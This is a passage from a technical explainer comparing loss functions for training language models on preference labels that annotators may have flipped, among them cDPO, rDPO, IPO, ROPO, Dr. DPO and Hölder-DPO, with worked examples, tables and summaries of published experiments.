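The first part is the ordinary loss on the label, and the second is the ordinary loss on the reversed label. With only two classes, a random draw picks the labelled class half the time, so ε is half of r. Szegedy and colleagues used an r of 0.1, which corresponds to an ε of 0.05. The formula also works for reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues trained reward models this way in 2024 and got better results on noisy data than with ordinary training.

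An older version of the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to its widely used training library, told users to choose cDPO by entering the probability, from 0 to 0.5, that a label is noisy. The current guide, *DPO Trainer*, describes that setting only for two other losses, one of which is rDPO. Researchers still compare new methods with cDPO, as in *DARC* (2026).

### Where the margin stops

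Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing subtracts ε from the weight ordinary DPO gives a pair, changing it from 1 − σ(h) to 1 − σ(h) − ε.

| Margin h | Weight in DPO | Weight in cDPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The weight reaches zero at h = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and is negative beyond it, so the pair then pushes the margin back down. This margin is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. Even a tiny ε therefore gives a pair with a single label a finite best margin, which it doesn't have under ordinary DPO.

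This also fixes the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found in DPO, because with a finite margin β matters again even when a few annotators are unanimous. But smoothing alone does not keep the model close to its reference. At β = 0.5, a margin of 1.39 means that the odds of the preferred answer are 16 times what they were under the reference model. At β = 0.1, Hugging Face's default, the same margin means that they are about a million times what they were.

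If the single label is wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39 in favour of the worse answer. The model still learns the mistake, but smoothing limits how strongly.

Smoothing also increases the relative weight of labels that the model contradicts. In ordinary DPO, a label that the model contradicts by a margin of 2.20 has 1.8 times the weight of a label at zero margin. With ε = 0.2 it has 2.3 times the weight, because smoothing subtracts the same amount from both weights, which increases their ratio.

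### Shrinking the signal twice

The result is different when labels on similar questions act together like many labels on one pair. With a true preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, ordinary DPO then learns the observed 0.74, a margin of 1.05. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 changes the target to

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644,

and the margin to 0.59. The clean labels would have given 2.20.

The developer entered the correct flip rate, but the result moved further from the truth because smoothing has the same average effect as flipping labels at random. The annotators' errors had already multiplied the distance between the true preference and one half by 0.6. Smoothing multiplies it by 0.6 again, leaving 36% of the original distance. At β = 0.5, the model now raises the odds of the better answer about 3-fold, compared with 8-fold without smoothing and 81-fold with clean labels.

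| True preference | Log-odds, clean labels | After 20% flips | After flips and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

The better answer stays ahead in every row, so smoothing does little harm here for a developer who needs only to know which of two answers is better. But it distorts the strength of the preferences, and the developer can't fix that by scaling everything up. Multiplying the last column by 3.7 would put the middle pair back at 2.20, but it would put the close call at 0.53, about a third too high, and the clearest case at 2.73, about 40% too low.

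In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) treat correcting for noisy labels as a weighting problem. Recovering 0.9 from 0.74 would require counting labels for the better answer about 3.2 times as much as labels for the worse one. Smoothing moves the best margin in the wrong direction, as if those labels counted only 0.64 times as much.

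A loss that exactly followed the assumption that labels are flipped at rate ε would be the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing the recorded label, which is (1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h). With many labels, that loss is lowest at the true preference, where σ(h) = 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO by taking the logarithms first and then averaging them. This gives an upper bound on the exact loss, but the bound is lowest at σ(h) = 0.644.

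Wei and colleagues call the problem oversmoothing and worked out when it occurs in ordinary classification. Some smoothing can be best even when all the labels are clean, because it restrains overconfidence. Random flips already provide part of that smoothing, so less needs to be added. In cDPO's terms, if the best ε for clean labels is 0.05 and 3% of labels are flipped, a little more smoothing still helps. Once the flip rate passes 5%, the best ε is negative, which amounts to a correction like rDPO's. In their experiments on small standard datasets, positive smoothing did best at low noise rates, and negative smoothing became more competitive as the noise increased.

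This reverses the usual advice to raise ε as the labels get worse. That advice makes sense when one click is the only evidence about a pair, because a 20% flip rate leaves a 20% chance that the click is wrong. It makes much less sense when hundreds of similar pairs have already averaged out the errors, leaving a weakened signal.

### The same doubt for every pair

A target of 0.8 is the right degree of belief in a label only if one of the two answers is definitely better and the click is the only evidence of which. The chance of a reversed label must also be the same for every pair and every annotator, whatever the answers contain. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) criticizes cDPO and two related losses on this last point, because they "treat every comparison alike".

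People probably don't make errors at the same rate on every pair. In the small study where participants repeated their comparisons after three days, they were barely more consistent than chance on pairs they had first called nearly equal. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear, with 5% of their labels wrong, and half are close, with 35% wrong, so the overall error rate is 20%. For a single label, the best margins given those error rates would be 2.94 on a clear pair and 0.62 on a close one. With ε = 0.2, cDPO sets a margin of 1.39 for both, which is too low for the clear pairs and too high for the close ones.

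The clear pairs include some of the most important ones. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom. One answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas, and the other warns against it. Almost any attentive annotator will choose the warning. Yet smoothing assigns that label the same 20% chance of being wrong as a label on two nearly identical greetings. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to give the dangerous answer as the warning, then at β = 0.5 the best cDPO model for that label alone is still 6 times as likely to give it. A smaller β removes most of this danger, but both labels still have the same best margin. And if training on other data has already raised the margin above 1.39, training on this label lowers it, even though the label favours the warning.

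Müller and colleagues observed a similar levelling in how image classifiers represented pictures of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. After ordinary training, a network's internal representation still showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Label smoothing nearly erased those differences by pushing every poodle to the same distance from the fish. The smoothed network still classified the pictures well, but a second network trained to copy its outputs performed worse than one trained to copy an unsmoothed network. A language model similarly learns from a reward model's scores, and differences in the size of those scores carry information. The comparison is only suggestive, because Müller and colleagues did not study preferences.

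A different smoothing rate for each pair would avoid some of this. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked what rate makes the training signal from one label closest to the signal that the true preference would give. Without smoothing, the signal is right on average but swings widely depending on which answer the annotator happened to choose. Smoothing reduces the swing by a factor of 1 − 2ε and introduces a bias. If one measures closeness by squared distance and no labels are flipped, the best compromise for a true preference of p is

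ε = 2p(1 − p).

The formula gives a rate of 0.48 for a preference of 0.6, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99. A uniform rate of 0.2 suits the 0.9 pair but is ten times too high for the 0.99 pair. However, the formula requires p, which the developer is trying to find out. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty from the model's own predictions. Votes from several annotators could also be used to estimate it.

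### When an item has few labels

The best argument for uniform smoothing concerns items with too few labels for averaging to remove the errors. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) compared smoothing with an exact correction for flips on a single item, such as an image that appears several times with independently chosen labels. Liu assumes a network large enough to memorise the targets each method produces. The exact correction subtracts the flip rate ε from the observed share of labels for a class and divides by 1 − 2ε, capping the result so that it stays between 0 and 1. It therefore exaggerates the majority among the observed labels, while smoothing reduces it.

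Suppose an item has three labels, two of them wrong, and the flip rate is 20%. The correction gives the right class a probability of 0.22, and smoothing gives it 0.40. If two of the three labels are right instead, the correction gives 0.78 and smoothing gives 0.60. Liu proves that, in general, for two classes, smoothing produces fewer errors than the correction when most of an item's labels are wrong and more when most are right.

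Wrong majorities are common only when an item has few labels. With 20% of labels flipped independently, a single label is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three 10% of the time, and a majority of nine 2% of the time. Liu calls smoothing a "safe" choice when an item has few labels and the noise is so high that a wrong majority is more likely than a right one. The second condition is never met when flips are independent and affect fewer than half the labels. With one label and 20% flips, the corrected model is right 80% of the time and the smoothed model 68%, if each gives answers in proportion to its probabilities, as Liu assumes.

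Smoothing does better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The corrected model is completely certain after one label, so its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the smoothed model. The right measure depends on how the scores are used. Ranking answers requires only the sign of the margin, which smoothing a single label doesn't change. If a developer trains a language model against the scores, their size matters too.

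Liu's analysis counts similar pictures as repeated appearances of one item, and similar preference comparisons can probably be treated in much the same way. A common kind of request, such as summarising a news article, may have thousands of related labels, so smoothing mostly weakens a preference they have already established. An unusual question about a rare disease may have only one label, and if that label is wrong, smoothing offers some protection by capping the margin.

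## Losses corrected for a known rate of flipped labels

In the running example, smoothing at the correct flip rate moved the learned preference from 0.74 to 0.644, when the truth was 0.9. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can reverse its effect instead of repeating it, with the exact correction that Liu compared with smoothing:

true preference = (observed frequency − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If 20% of labels are flipped and the observed frequency is 0.74, the corrected frequency is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. This correction is useless for a pair with only one label, because the observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the result falls below 0 or above 1. Two loss functions instead apply the correction during training, where it acts on the averages that a model learns from many similar pairs.

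### Adding flips to the prediction

One of them leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, the exact loss for which cDPO substitutes an upper bound:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

In the running example, the loss is lowest at the true preference of 0.9, because adding 20% flips to that prediction gives the observed 0.74. After training, the developer drops the flip step and uses h itself. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* traces this likelihood form to a 1988 paper by J. B. Copas on regression with contaminated data. Researchers who train image classifiers call it forward correction. According to *Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023), forward correction leads to the right answer as data accumulate, if the developer has the right model of the errors.

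### Subtracting flips from the loss

Robust DPO, or rDPO, keeps the prediction and changes how each label counts. Chowdhury and colleagues define its loss as

[(1 − ε) × (−log σ(h)) − ε × (−log σ(−h))] / (1 − 2ε).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the recorded label, and the second is the ordinary loss on its reverse.

Let L be the ordinary loss on the correct label and L′ the ordinary loss on the wrong one. The rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε) if the record is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and [(1 − ε)L′ − εL] / (1 − 2ε) if it is flipped, which has probability ε. Averaging the two with these probabilities cancels the L′ terms, whose coefficients before the division are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε). The coefficient of L is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which becomes 1 after the division. The average is therefore L whatever the margin, so the rDPO loss is an unbiased estimate of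 the loss on the correct label.

At a flip rate of 20%, each label has a weight of 1.33 for the answer it favours and −0.33 for the other. Of 100 labels in the running example, 74 favour A and 26 favour B. Their combined weight is 74 × 1.33 − 26 × 0.33 = 90 for A and 26 × 1.33 − 74 × 0.33 = 10 for B. Training proceeds as if on 100 clean labels, and the best margin is 2.20 again.

The correction also lets the Bradley–Terry model fit the data again after flips have distorted it. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the corrected frequencies return to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988, and one set of scores fits all three. The proof doesn't depend on the logistic function, so the same correction works for reward models and other preference losses.

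Chowdhury and colleagues criticize the likelihood form because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. They are right about the difference, but a developer needs the minimum in the right place more than the right loss everywhere, and both forms have their minimum at 0.9. The forms differ in how training reaches that minimum and in what happens when there are few labels.

### Smoothing at a negative rate

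rDPO differs from conservative DPO (cDPO) only in a minus sign and the division by 1 − 2ε. At a 20% flip rate, cDPO trains towards a soft label of 0.8 and rDPO towards 1.33. The loss formula still works with a target above 1, even though such a target is not a probability. Wei and colleagues call training with such targets negative label smoothing. In their three-class example, a smoothing rate of −0.3 gives a picture labelled "dog" a target of 1.2 for dog and −0.1 each for cat and deer.

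Their formula for the best smoothing rate shows when the sign should change. Smoothing at rate r (twice the ε of cDPO) multiplies the distance between a preference and one half by 1 − r. Flips at rate e multiply it by 1 − 2e. If r* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, noisy labels need a rate r for which (1 − r)(1 − 2e) = 1 − r*. Solving for r gives

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e).

If training on clean labels works best without smoothing and 20% of labels are flipped, the smoothing rate r is −0.67 and the target 1 − r/2 is 1.33, the same as in rDPO. If a rate of r* = 0.1 works best on clean labels, r is −0.5 when 20% are flipped.

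cDPO and rDPO make the same assumption about annotators but push in opposite directions, cDPO towards the right degree of belief in a single label and rDPO towards the preference behind many labels. The two are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents the cDPO loss, which has a plus sign and no division, as the rDPO loss. A developer who copied that formula would get 0.644 where rDPO gives 0.9.

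Real networks do not follow the formula exactly. Wei and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the labels in the image dataset CIFAR-100. Ordinary training then reached 48.0% accuracy, the best positive smoothing rate 54.3%, and the best negative rate 58.4%. Positive smoothing is the wrong direction according to the formula, but it still beat no smoothing, probably because it also discourages a network from memorising individual labels. Training with negative smoothing often settled on a poor solution on these larger datasets, so the researchers also tried starting from a network that had already received some ordinary training, and reported the better result for each rate.

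### The cost in data

Dividing by 1 − 2ε amplifies the random variation in the labels along with the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of rDPO grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), so rDPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match the accuracy of DPO on clean labels.

| Flip rate | Error multiplied by | Data multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
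| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 |

The proof covers simplified models in which only the last layer learns, and it assumes that the reference model produces a good variety of answers. For full neural networks, the bound on the error does not shrink to zero, however much data the developer collects.

For a single pair, the number of extra labels needed to offset flips depends on how one-sided the preference is. A 20% flip rate multiplies the labels needed by about 2.8 on a near-tie and by 5.9 on the running example. The increase is larger in the running example because clean labels that split 90 to 10 vary little, and flips make them vary much more. The estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 clean labels, and 7.3 points with 100 noisy labels and a perfect correction.

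No choice of loss can avoid this added error. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies labels that are flipped on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. A program reverses each choice with a fixed probability before the developer sees it, so nobody can be sure what a particular annotator chose, but the flip rate is known. The paper proves that every method of estimating the scores from such labels has an added squared error that grows like 1 / (1 − 2ε)² as the flip rate ε approaches one half. It also introduced an early version of the corrected loss.

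### Pairs with only one label

Preference datasets mostly have one label per pair, and the two corrections behave very differently in that case. The table shows how strongly a label pushes the margin up at a flip rate of 20%, depending on the model's current margin.

| Margin h | Ordinary DPO | Likelihood form | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
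| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The rDPO weight is the ordinary DPO weight plus a constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the margin grows. With many labels this does no harm, because labels for the other answer push the margin back down. At a margin of 2.20, 74 labels pushing up with weight 0.43 balance 26 pushing down with weight 1.23. A single label has nothing to balance it, and its rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows, reaching −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at 100. Ordinary DPO also puts the best margin for a single label at infinity, but its push shrinks toward zero as the margin grows.

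If that lone label is wrong, a flexible enough model learns the mistake with increasing confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves faster than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped label, but argue that its gains on correct labels outweigh this because fewer than half the labels are flipped. That argument holds on average over many similar pairs, but it doesn't help with an unusual question that appears only once.

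Even with ten labels, the best margin is often infinite. If the true preference is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, eight or more of the ten labels favour the better answer about half the time. The corrected preference is then at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1, which makes the best margin infinite. With 100 labels, this still happens about one time in ten. In practice, short training and shared parameters limit the margins, as they do in ordinary DPO, but rDPO depends more on these limits.

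In the likelihood form, the push is strongest at a margin of −0.69 and fades on either side. A label that the model contradicts at a margin of −4.60 has a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. This is reasonable if some labels are flipped, as the loss assumes, because when the model is almost certain that the other answer is better, a flip is the most likely explanation for the label. But a model that has become confident for bad reasons will also give little weight to the correct labels that could fix its mistake. The loss is also concave below −0.69, while standard convergence proofs assume convexity. In the privacy paper, Chowdhury and colleagues could prove their guarantee for the likelihood form only when flips were rare relative to the largest margins, and they designed the corrected loss to remove that restriction.

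The likelihood loss has a low minimum, which is −log 0.6, or 0.511, when 40% of labels are flipped. Toner and Storkey compare this with 0.673, the loss of an ideal model that knows every correct answer but not which labels are flipped. A model whose training loss is between these two values has begun to memorise flipped labels. Toner and Storkey propose reversing the direction of training whenever the average loss on a batch drops below the ideal value, and found that this made image classifiers considerably more robust.

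Their estimate of that value assumes that every item has one right answer, and at 20% flips it is 0.500. For a pair on which people really split 90 to 10, the ideal loss at the same flip rate is 0.573, so a developer who applied their estimate to preferences would allow some memorising.

### A misjudged rate

Both corrections need a flip rate, and overestimating it has different effects from underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the developer enters 0.2. A true preference of 0.9 then gives an observed frequency of 0.82, and the corrected preference is (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.03. No finite margin can fit a probability above 1. Under rDPO, the margin grows and the loss falls without limit, however many labels there are. Under the likelihood form, the margin also grows without limit, because the model can't predict a frequency above 0.8, but the loss stays finite and the gradient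 shrinks toward zero as the margin grows.

The next table gives the corrected preference for a pair with a true preference of 0.9.

| Rate entered | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.2 | True rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Setting the rate too low corrects only part of the damage but is still better than no correction. Setting it too high can turn a strong preference into an absolute one. When the true rate is 0.1 and the developer enters 0.2, this happens to every pair with a true preference above 0.875. A developer unsure of the rate should therefore choose one near the low end of the plausible range. The disagreement rate between annotators is usually too high to use because it usually exceeds their error rate.

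Wei and colleagues measured how overcorrection affects training on Waveform, a small two-class dataset. When they flipped 10% of the labels and corrected for 10%, the average loss was 0.198, close to the 0.180 that ordinary training reached on clean labels. Correcting the same labels for 20% lowered the loss to −28, and correcting for 30% lowered it to about −62,000. This warning sign is at least easy to spot, since the training loss is far below zero.

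A flip rate that is right on average can still be wrong for most pairs. Suppose again that annotators mislabel 5% of clear pairs and 35% of close ones, and that the developer corrects every pair for a 20% flip rate. A clear pair with a true preference of 0.99 has an observed frequency of 0.94, and the correction raises it to 1.24, which is impossible for a probability. A close pair with a true preference of 0.6 has an observed frequency of 0.53, and the correction raises it only to 0.55. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of cDPO and rDPO, and estimate a separate flip probability for each pair instead.

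When the judgment is "correct" or "incorrect" rather than a choice between two answers, one kind of mistake may be more common than the other. The correction then needs both error rates. It takes the observed pass rate, subtracts the share of wrong answers that pass, and divides the result by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to math problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If half the answers were correct, this checker would pass 58.7% of them. Correcting with both rates recovers the 50%, while using their average, 24.9%, in place of each gives 67%.

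### Estimating the rate

The labels on one pair can't reveal the flip rate, but a large dataset gives some evidence of it, because flips limit how often labels can agree with a model's predictions. If agreement never exceeds 80%, even in the groups of comparisons where the model predicts the strongest preferences, a 20% flip rate would explain it. So would a population that is divided on those questions, or a model too crude to recognise the clear cases, so the inference depends on the model's scores being right.

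*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the likelihood form in this way. The researchers fitted the scores on four fifths of the comparisons and estimated the flip rate on the rest, because a model that has partly memorised the flips underestimates the rate on its own training data. To check the method, they reversed 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the labels and gave the estimator only the corrupted versions. They point out that only rates below one half can be identified, because reversing all the scores and replacing a rate of 0.2 with 0.8 would give the same predictions.

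Pan and colleagues are doubtful about this approach for language models. They call estimates of error rates brittle when a reward model has so many features. Many developers try several rates and keep the one that performs best on held-out data, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. But held-out labels usually come from the same annotators, so they contain flips too.

### Tests of the corrections

The first tests of rDPO, in 2024, used models that were small for the time. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them positively. A separate sentiment classifier provided the true score of each review. The researchers discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, which left 10,000 pairs for training, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average score of the new reviews after 1,000 training steps. The same model trained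 by DPO on clean labels scored 0.99.

| Method, with 40% flips | Average score |
|---|---|
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |

When they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, the corrected loss scored 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. Smoothing helped the reward model, although it had made direct training worse.

This test suited rDPO in several ways. The flips were random by design. The classifier's scores determined every label before the flips, so the true preference probability for each pair was 1, and an overly large margin did no harm. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, fewer than two passes over the data, which left little time for the unbounded loss to do damage.

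The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without adding any flips. The researchers tried assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO and got the best accuracy at 0.1. They then compared the methods by how much each raised the model's win rate against the answers annotators had preferred.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, rate 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
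| rDPO, rate 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The gain for rDPO is modest on the smaller model and larger on the bigger one. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the flip rate to suit rDPO, used the same rate for cDPO, and did not report how much results varied between training runs. Still, the best rate, 0.1, fits Wu's estimate that 10 to 15% of the labels in this dataset are wrong.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) measured the error directly in a simulation. It generated artificial comparisons from a known set of preference weights, flipped some of the labels, and recorded how far each method's estimated weights were from the true ones, as a fraction of the true weights' size. Each correction used the positive flip rate that did best on a separate set of clean labels.

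| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | Likelihood form | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.311 | 0.445 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 0.303 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.404 | 0.436 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

When no labels were flipped, correcting for flips anyway nearly doubled the error with the likelihood form and nearly tripled it with rDPO. At a 10% flip rate, both corrections clearly beat ordinary training, and at 20% they roughly halved its error. Smoothing did worse than ordinary training at every rate. The likelihood form was consistently slightly better than rDPO when labels were flipped, and much better when none were. In the same paper's test on a language model, rDPO with the true flip rate recovered part of the performance lost to flipped labels, while cDPO recovered none.

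Nearly all of this improvement was in the estimated strength of the preferences. A model's ranking of answers depends on the direction of its weights. Averaged over the four positive flip rates, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for both DPO and rDPO, and 0.374 for the likelihood form. Random flips had weakened the estimated preferences without changing their direction, so a developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better gains almost nothing from either correction.

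The researchers then made flips more likely on comparisons that scored high on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as if annotators tended to misjudge a certain kind of answer. When this feature had a lopsided distribution, the flips did change the direction of the weights. The angle rose to 0.591 for DPO, 0.592 for rDPO and 0.571 for the likelihood form, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. Both corrections restored some of the strength of the preferences but left their direction wrong.

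## Losses that limit the pull of any single label

Developers rarely know the flip rate that rDPO and the likelihood form require, and neither loss corrects errors that depend on the content of the answers. Several other methods need no flip rate. They limit how far a label can move the margin, how strongly it influences training, or how much training relies on any one interpretation of the labels. Each has its own setting that partly serves the same purpose as the flip rate.

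### A fixed target for every pair

DPO loses its tie to the reference model when a few annotators agree unanimously. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced this to its use of log-odds. On that scale, raising a preference from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for as much as raising one from 0.50 to 0.67, and a preference of 1 counts infinitely. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred rather than its log-odds, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for one label is

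(h − 1/2)².

The best margin for a single label is therefore 0.5, whatever the value of β. This margin multiplies the preferred answer's odds under the reference model by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1. Conservative DPO with a 20% smoothing rate allows the odds to grow by a factor of 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1.

If many people label a pair and a share q of them prefer A, IPO's best margin is q − 1/2. In the running example, the margin is 0.40 with clean labels, and flipping 20% of them lowers it to 0.24. For a true preference of 0.99, the margins are 0.49 and 0.29. Random flips at this rate shrink every margin by 40%, so a developer can undo the effect by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3. This correction doesn't work for DPO, because flips shrink the margins of its clearest preferences most. IPO's drawback is that it barely separates preferences of 0.9 and 0.99, even when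 every label is right.

IPO limits the margin a label can produce, but not the strength of its pull. The pull is proportional to the margin's distance from 0.5, so a label that the model contradicts by a margin of 2.20 pulls 5.4 times as hard as one on which the model is undecided, compared with 1.8 times in DPO. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) examined five preference losses in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* and classed IPO as the only one that gives wrong labels unbounded influence.

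Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, found another flaw in IPO. Suppose annotators prefer C to B and B to A. IPO sets each of those gaps to its target, so C leads A by twice the target. If an annotator then compares C with A and prefers C, the lead falls to 1.33 times the target, because IPO pushes that gap toward the target too. The new label should have increased the lead or at least left it unchanged.

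Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one of them, one answer beat each of its three rivals with probability 0.75, while another beat one rival with probability 0.99 but usually lost to the other two. With β at 0.1, IPO favoured the consistent winner and DPO favoured the answer with one lopsided win. Results on language models are mixed. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on summaries of Reddit posts, IPO had a lower win rate than DPO with Mistral-7B (45.2% against 49.6%) but a higher one with Llama-2-7B (51.6% against 35.2%).

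### Labels that the model contradicts

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO to weaken the pull of exactly those labels that IPO strengthens. Its loss adds a term to DPO's:

[4α / (1 + α)²] × [−log σ(h) + α σ(−h)].

The new term, σ(−h), levels off at 1 when the model strongly contradicts a label, so it stops pulling the model toward that label. The setting α, which was 14 in the main experiments, controls how much this term counts. ROPO suppresses pairs whose labels the model contradicts, which the paper describes as pairs with high uncertainty. Pairs on which the model is undecided get almost the highest weight.

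When a pair has many labels, the new term alone is lowest when the model is certain of the majority's choice. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change the majority, so they don't change the result. But this protection comes from ignoring the size of the majority. With α at 14, the combined loss turns the running example's observed preference of 0.74 into 0.97, when the true preference is 0.9. It turns an observed preference of 0.56 into 0.81, when the true preference is 0.6. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities.

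ROPO also alternates training with a filter that discards the pairs with the highest loss, usually the top 20%. In a test on the Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in that top fifth had flipped labels, compared with 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. The other 40% in ROPO's top fifth were unflipped, and the filter would have discarded them too.

ROPO recovers the prompts it discards by having the model write new answers to them. It pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. That pair always contains the original answer that the model already scores higher. So if the filter discarded the original pair because the model's scores contradicted the label, the replacement trains the model towards the answer that the annotator rejected.

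When 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset were flipped, Mistral-7B trained with DPO had a win rate of 82.7% against an older OpenAI model. ROPO's loss raised this to 86.3%, and adding the filter raised it to 88.1%. Adding the replacement pairs lowered it to 87.7%, although they helped when there were no added flips. On the Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, the full method reached 75.8%, compared with 49.6% for DPO.

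Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well under the worst reweighting of its data within a set distance of the original. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

−β′ log [average of σ(h)^(1/β′)],

where the average runs over all pairs and a lower β′ gives less influence to labels that the model contradicts. They present this as protection against the worst case, but their formula selects the reweighting under which the model already fits the data best. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that the loss is a soft minimum, which lowers the weight of pairs with a high loss. With β′ = 1, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 has nine times the weight of a label at 0.1.

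A real worst-case method increases the pull of some labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents two methods that train against a set of preference models, in case the people who use a system want different things from the people who labelled its data. One of them, KLDPO, gives more weight to pairs with above-average loss. This helps a minority whose preferences the model fits poorly, but it also amplifies flipped labels.

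Dr. DPO doesn't require a flip rate, but β′ has a similar effect. If each pair has many labels and the model can fit it separately, any β′ of 1 or less drives the model's probability for the majority's choice to 1. A β′ of 2 doubles the log-odds. In the running example, this turns 0.74 into 0.89, which is almost exactly right. It would also turn a clean 0.9 into 0.99, because the doubling doesn't depend on whether any labels were flipped.

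Fujisawa and colleagues want the influence of a flipped label to fall all the way to zero as the label becomes more extreme. Statisticians call this the redescending property, and *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) recommends it for stable inference. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, has several versions, one of which is

γM − (1 + γ) × [average of σ(h)^γ],

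where γ is a positive number and M is the average of σ(h)^γ that the model would expect if its own predictions were right. A label that the model considers almost impossible adds nearly nothing to the second average. The effect is to multiply the label's weight in DPO by σ(h)^γ.

The claim that only Hölder-DPO has the redescending property is doubtful. Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that lack it, but differentiating Dr. DPO's formula gives a weight that also falls to zero. Their proof covers only the part of the influence that depends on the flipped label. The 2013 paper, which considers the whole influence, shows that for statistical models in general only some members of the Hölder family have the property, and the version above isn't one of them.

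The table shows how strongly a label pushes the margin up under each loss. The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Margin h | DPO | IPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, and Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.99 | 5.10 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −1.70 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
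| 4.60 | 0.01 | −4.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

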